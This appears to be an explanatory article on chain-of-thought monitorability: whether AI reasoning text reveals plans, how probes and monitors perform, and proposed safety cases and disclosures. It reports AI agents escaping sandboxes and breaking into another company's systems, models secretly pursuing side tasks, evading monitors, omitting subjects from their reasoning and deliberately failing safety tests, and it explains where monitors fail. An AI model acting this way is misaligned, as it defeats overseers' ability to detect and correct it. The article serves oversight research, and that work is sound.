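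A standard transformer has to write down intermediate steps to work through a long enough chain of reasoning. But it can write them in its reply to the user, and an agent can also write them in code, files or messages that it later reads back. A monitor that checks only the text labelled as reasoning could miss them. Models that feed vectors back to their lower layers don't have to write the steps down.

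Also, even if the premise holds, only some of the reasoning has to be in the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the visible part might look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

A model can need its written reasoning even when people can't follow it. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a task in which a model has to track coin flips. When training penalised long reasoning, the model still needed the text, but its abbreviations became so ambiguous that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. Something similar may be happening in real systems. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that when OpenAI published reasoning from misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language "translations" beside the originals.

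*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways a monitor's reading can fail. The text may omit relevant information, it may state the information in a way that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. A better monitor can avoid misjudgements and perhaps decipher awkward language, but it can't recover omitted information. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for the first two problems, one for how much of the necessary reasoning the text covers and one for how legible it is. An ordinary language model can assign both scores.

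Developers may be able to counteract the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, adding an explicit training objective made models easier to monitor, including some whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet clear whether these gains would last through further training.

### Levels of necessity

Researchers had long known that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that this had happened only on tasks where the model didn't need the text and was justifying an answer it already had. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes exceptions and replaces the division between necessary and unnecessary text with four levels. In its example, a model diagnoses a patient, and a monitor has to determine whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

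| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is so easy that the model could answer at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | Processing the factor that interests the monitor | Age slightly biases many of the written steps and can't have its effect separately from them |
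| 3.m | At least m passes in a row devoted mainly to that factor | The model reasons at length about the patient's age |

Each level in the table also meets the conditions of the levels above it. A model may therefore need its chain of thought to complete the whole task but not to do the part the monitor is looking for.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on tasks that models can rarely solve without reasoning. In one, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. For each fact about each patient, they generated up to 2,000 chains of thought with the fact in the prompt and up to 2,000 without it, and compared how often the model was right. They then calculated the same kind of score as in the study of looped models, which compares how often the correct chains gave the fact as a reason with the smallest share of correct answers that must have depended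 on it. A perfect score is 1.

Another language model judged whether each chain used the fact in its reasoning rather than merely repeating it from the prompt. To reach Level 1, the researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent when it had to answer immediately, so the model couldn't have been justifying a diagnosis it had already made.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 percent. These two factors almost never appeared as reasons in the chains, so both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also went largely unmentioned in a second medical task, which had 48 possible diagnoses.

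The researchers then tested whether these influences could have arisen only when the model gave its final answer. They took chains of reasoning written without the fact, stopped each where the model had settled on an answer, and revealed the fact only for the final answer. This produced about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have arisen while the model was reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2. The test held fixed both the words the model chose and the activations stored alongside them, so the influence could have come through either.

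This is a serious problem for a monitor that has to discover why a model did something, but less of a problem for detecting a long plan. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis by slightly changing many small judgements, whereas a plan with many dependent steps needs a series of passes devoted to it, as in Level 3.m. Bürger and colleagues expect text to become monitorable at that level if m is large enough and training hasn't made the reasoning illegible or taught the model to control what it reveals. They think Emmons and colleagues' experiments, which found nearly perfect monitorability, probably reached that level. But nobody has measured how large m has to be, or at which level real misbehaviour occurs. Bürger and colleagues studied only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score on their measure by listing every fact as a reason.

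### What text and actions reveal in practice

Monitors can catch far more when they can read a model's reasoning. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) had models secretly carry out a side task while doing another job. When GPT-5 was the agent, the catch rate was more than 50 percentage points higher for monitors that could read its reasoning than for those that couldn't. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning.

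The best-known real case is from July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). This estimate is plausible because the agents wrote a great deal. METR and Redwood Research were later able to investigate the incident from about 1,300 transcripts.

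Actions are harder to interpret. According to 凤凰网, recent models in the AI Security Institute's tests evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, but the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. The Institute also found that recent models are better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. So long plans seem easier to detect than short ones in both text and actions.

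Monitoring both a model's reasoning and its actions also leaves less room for dangerous behavior than monitoring only one. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) explains that a model could work out at length how to make its actions look innocent if nobody read its reasoning, or do something blatant that takes hardly any reasoning if nobody checked its actions.

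That protection is weakest when the action looks ordinary. A model that deliberately fails a safety test gives the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the ability. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue.

The table compares what each kind of monitoring could show, from a choice within one pass to a plan that takes thousands of tokens.

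| Kind of plan | Evidence so far | Text | Actions | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no choice in one pass | Probes predicted tool calls before the first reasoning token | Perhaps only a justification | The act itself, once it happens | A probe trained on similar choices may predict it |
| A goal stored for several words | Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" | Only hints until the goal appears | The finished output | The goal, if the probe reads the right position |
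| A routine learned in training | Transformers reproduced routes from their weights | Little working | A recognisable series of steps | Unclear, since a probe would need examples of the routine |
| A hidden influence on long reasoning | The thyroid experiment | The working, but often not the cause | A pattern over many cases | Perhaps the influence, but not how much it mattered |
| A long plan worked out in text | Accuracy fell to guessing when filler replaced written steps | Many of the steps, if a reader can follow them | Each step as the model takes it | In the models tested, only a short distance ahead |
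| A long plan in vectors that the model feeds back | Such designs exist, but the one tested seems to use feedback over only a few tokens | Possibly nothing | Each step as the model takes it | The only possible view before the model acts |

### Probes as monitors

A probe could cover some of the cases where text reveals little, because it doesn't depend on the model writing anything down. It adds hardly any computation, can check every token, and could raise an alarm before the model acts.

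Researchers who study planning have to show that the model uses what a probe finds, but someone using a probe to monitor the model mainly needs it to predict correctly. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that an observation is useful if it helps us identify some aspect of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model chose them. A probe that detects a suspicious situation could therefore be worth having even if it never finds the plan.

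But such a probe may add nothing to what the prompt already shows. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, tested this on a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on a task whose input could leak the reward. Probes at every loop depth scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing, but so did probes on the same model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input before the model had processed it. A single bit recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99, so the probes may have detected the leak rather than an intention to cheat.

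The leak alone could explain the probes' scores, so the scores are no evidence of what the loops computed. This result doesn't rule out using probes to find plans in a looped model, because the model was tiny and the input was enough for a perfect score, which the loops could not improve. Fatima identifies three kinds of exploit for which depth should matter and recommends that every such study compare its probes with probes on the input.

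Long tasks are a further difficulty. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whom Henry quotes, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those involving complex environments and long chains of thought. Using a probe also requires access to the model. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident could in principle have recomputed the agents' activations by running the same text through the same weights. However, although the transcripts were still available, METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

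For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how oversight may change. In a personal comment on that work, Taylor says that people can usually catch today's models deliberately misbehaving, for example by reading their reasoning. Taylor adds that if researchers give a model a hidden goal and the model is aware of it, people can usually discover the goal, for example by examining the model's internals. Taylor warns that both tasks may become much harder as models get better at subverting oversight and recognising their situation.

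The AI Security Institute concluded in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), it still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own.

### Safety cases based on written reasoning

Developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because the models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes an argument for models that no longer lack this ability. The developer shows that the model can't do the dangerous task without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would notice if the model used its chain of thought to do it. For a model that might escape from a server, this means testing whether it can escape without writing any reasoning, and whether a monitor flags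 reasoning about escape.

The tests without written reasoning can overstate or understate what the model can do silently. They overstate it if the model can do its working in the reply, but this error is relatively safe because it makes the developer too cautious. They understate it if the model deliberately underperforms, or if they don't give it filler tokens that it could use for parallel computation. The developer may then rely on a monitor to catch planning that the model doesn't write down.

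Schulz's argument doesn't require the text to be a complete or accurate account of the model's reasoning. The model may leave things out or add irrelevant remarks, as long as it can't do the dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing. A monitor could therefore miss the role of a patient's sex in a diagnosis and still support a safety case about escape, which depends on detecting the reasoning needed to escape. But developers also have to test whether a model can evade the monitor, since experiments have shown that models can do so with enough training. Any catastrophe that a model could cause without monitorable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

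Better performance without written reasoning could weaken the first half of the argument. Neither Astra's 40-minute result in mathematics nor its weaker results on puzzles show whether it could escape from a server without written reasoning. A developer would have to test Astra directly on the dangerous tasks, and repeat the tests for each new model.

### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can check such an argument only if developers publish the relevant evidence. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose one disclosure for each.

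| Condition | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| The model writes reasoning and needs it for complex tasks | Access for qualified outsiders to the full text and relevant details of the architecture |
| People can read the text | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from tests for several kinds of unfaithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
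| The text adds to what actions show | Detection rates with and without access to it |

Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company had disclosed everything on the list, but every item had been disclosed by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. Davies and Bearman hope that publication will discourage developers from letting monitorability decline, but they acknowledge that OpenAI reported a substantial decrease for Astra and released the model anyway.

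Redwood Research wants disclosure to begin before release, because a company can abandon an unmonitorable design more easily at an early stage. Its proposal covers internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would regularly report these models' opaque serial depth and the results of monitorability tests, perhaps every six months. They would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability. Outside experts would verify the reports. Interviews with employees might be enough to verify the architecture, so the company would not have to reveal the design.

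Neither depth nor monitorability test results would be enough alone. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth is relatively easy to quantify, while it is unclear how best to measure monitorability. But Redwood Research warns that a measure of depth would barely reflect communication between agents that share parts of their KV caches. A commenter on the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors) argues that monitorability tests will make models look safer than they are if the architecture isn't also considered. The commenter suggests that companies make commitments about both.

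These proposals would reveal the trade-off between performance and monitorability, but developers would still decide how to balance the two. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It adds that other considerations may override this concern about readability.
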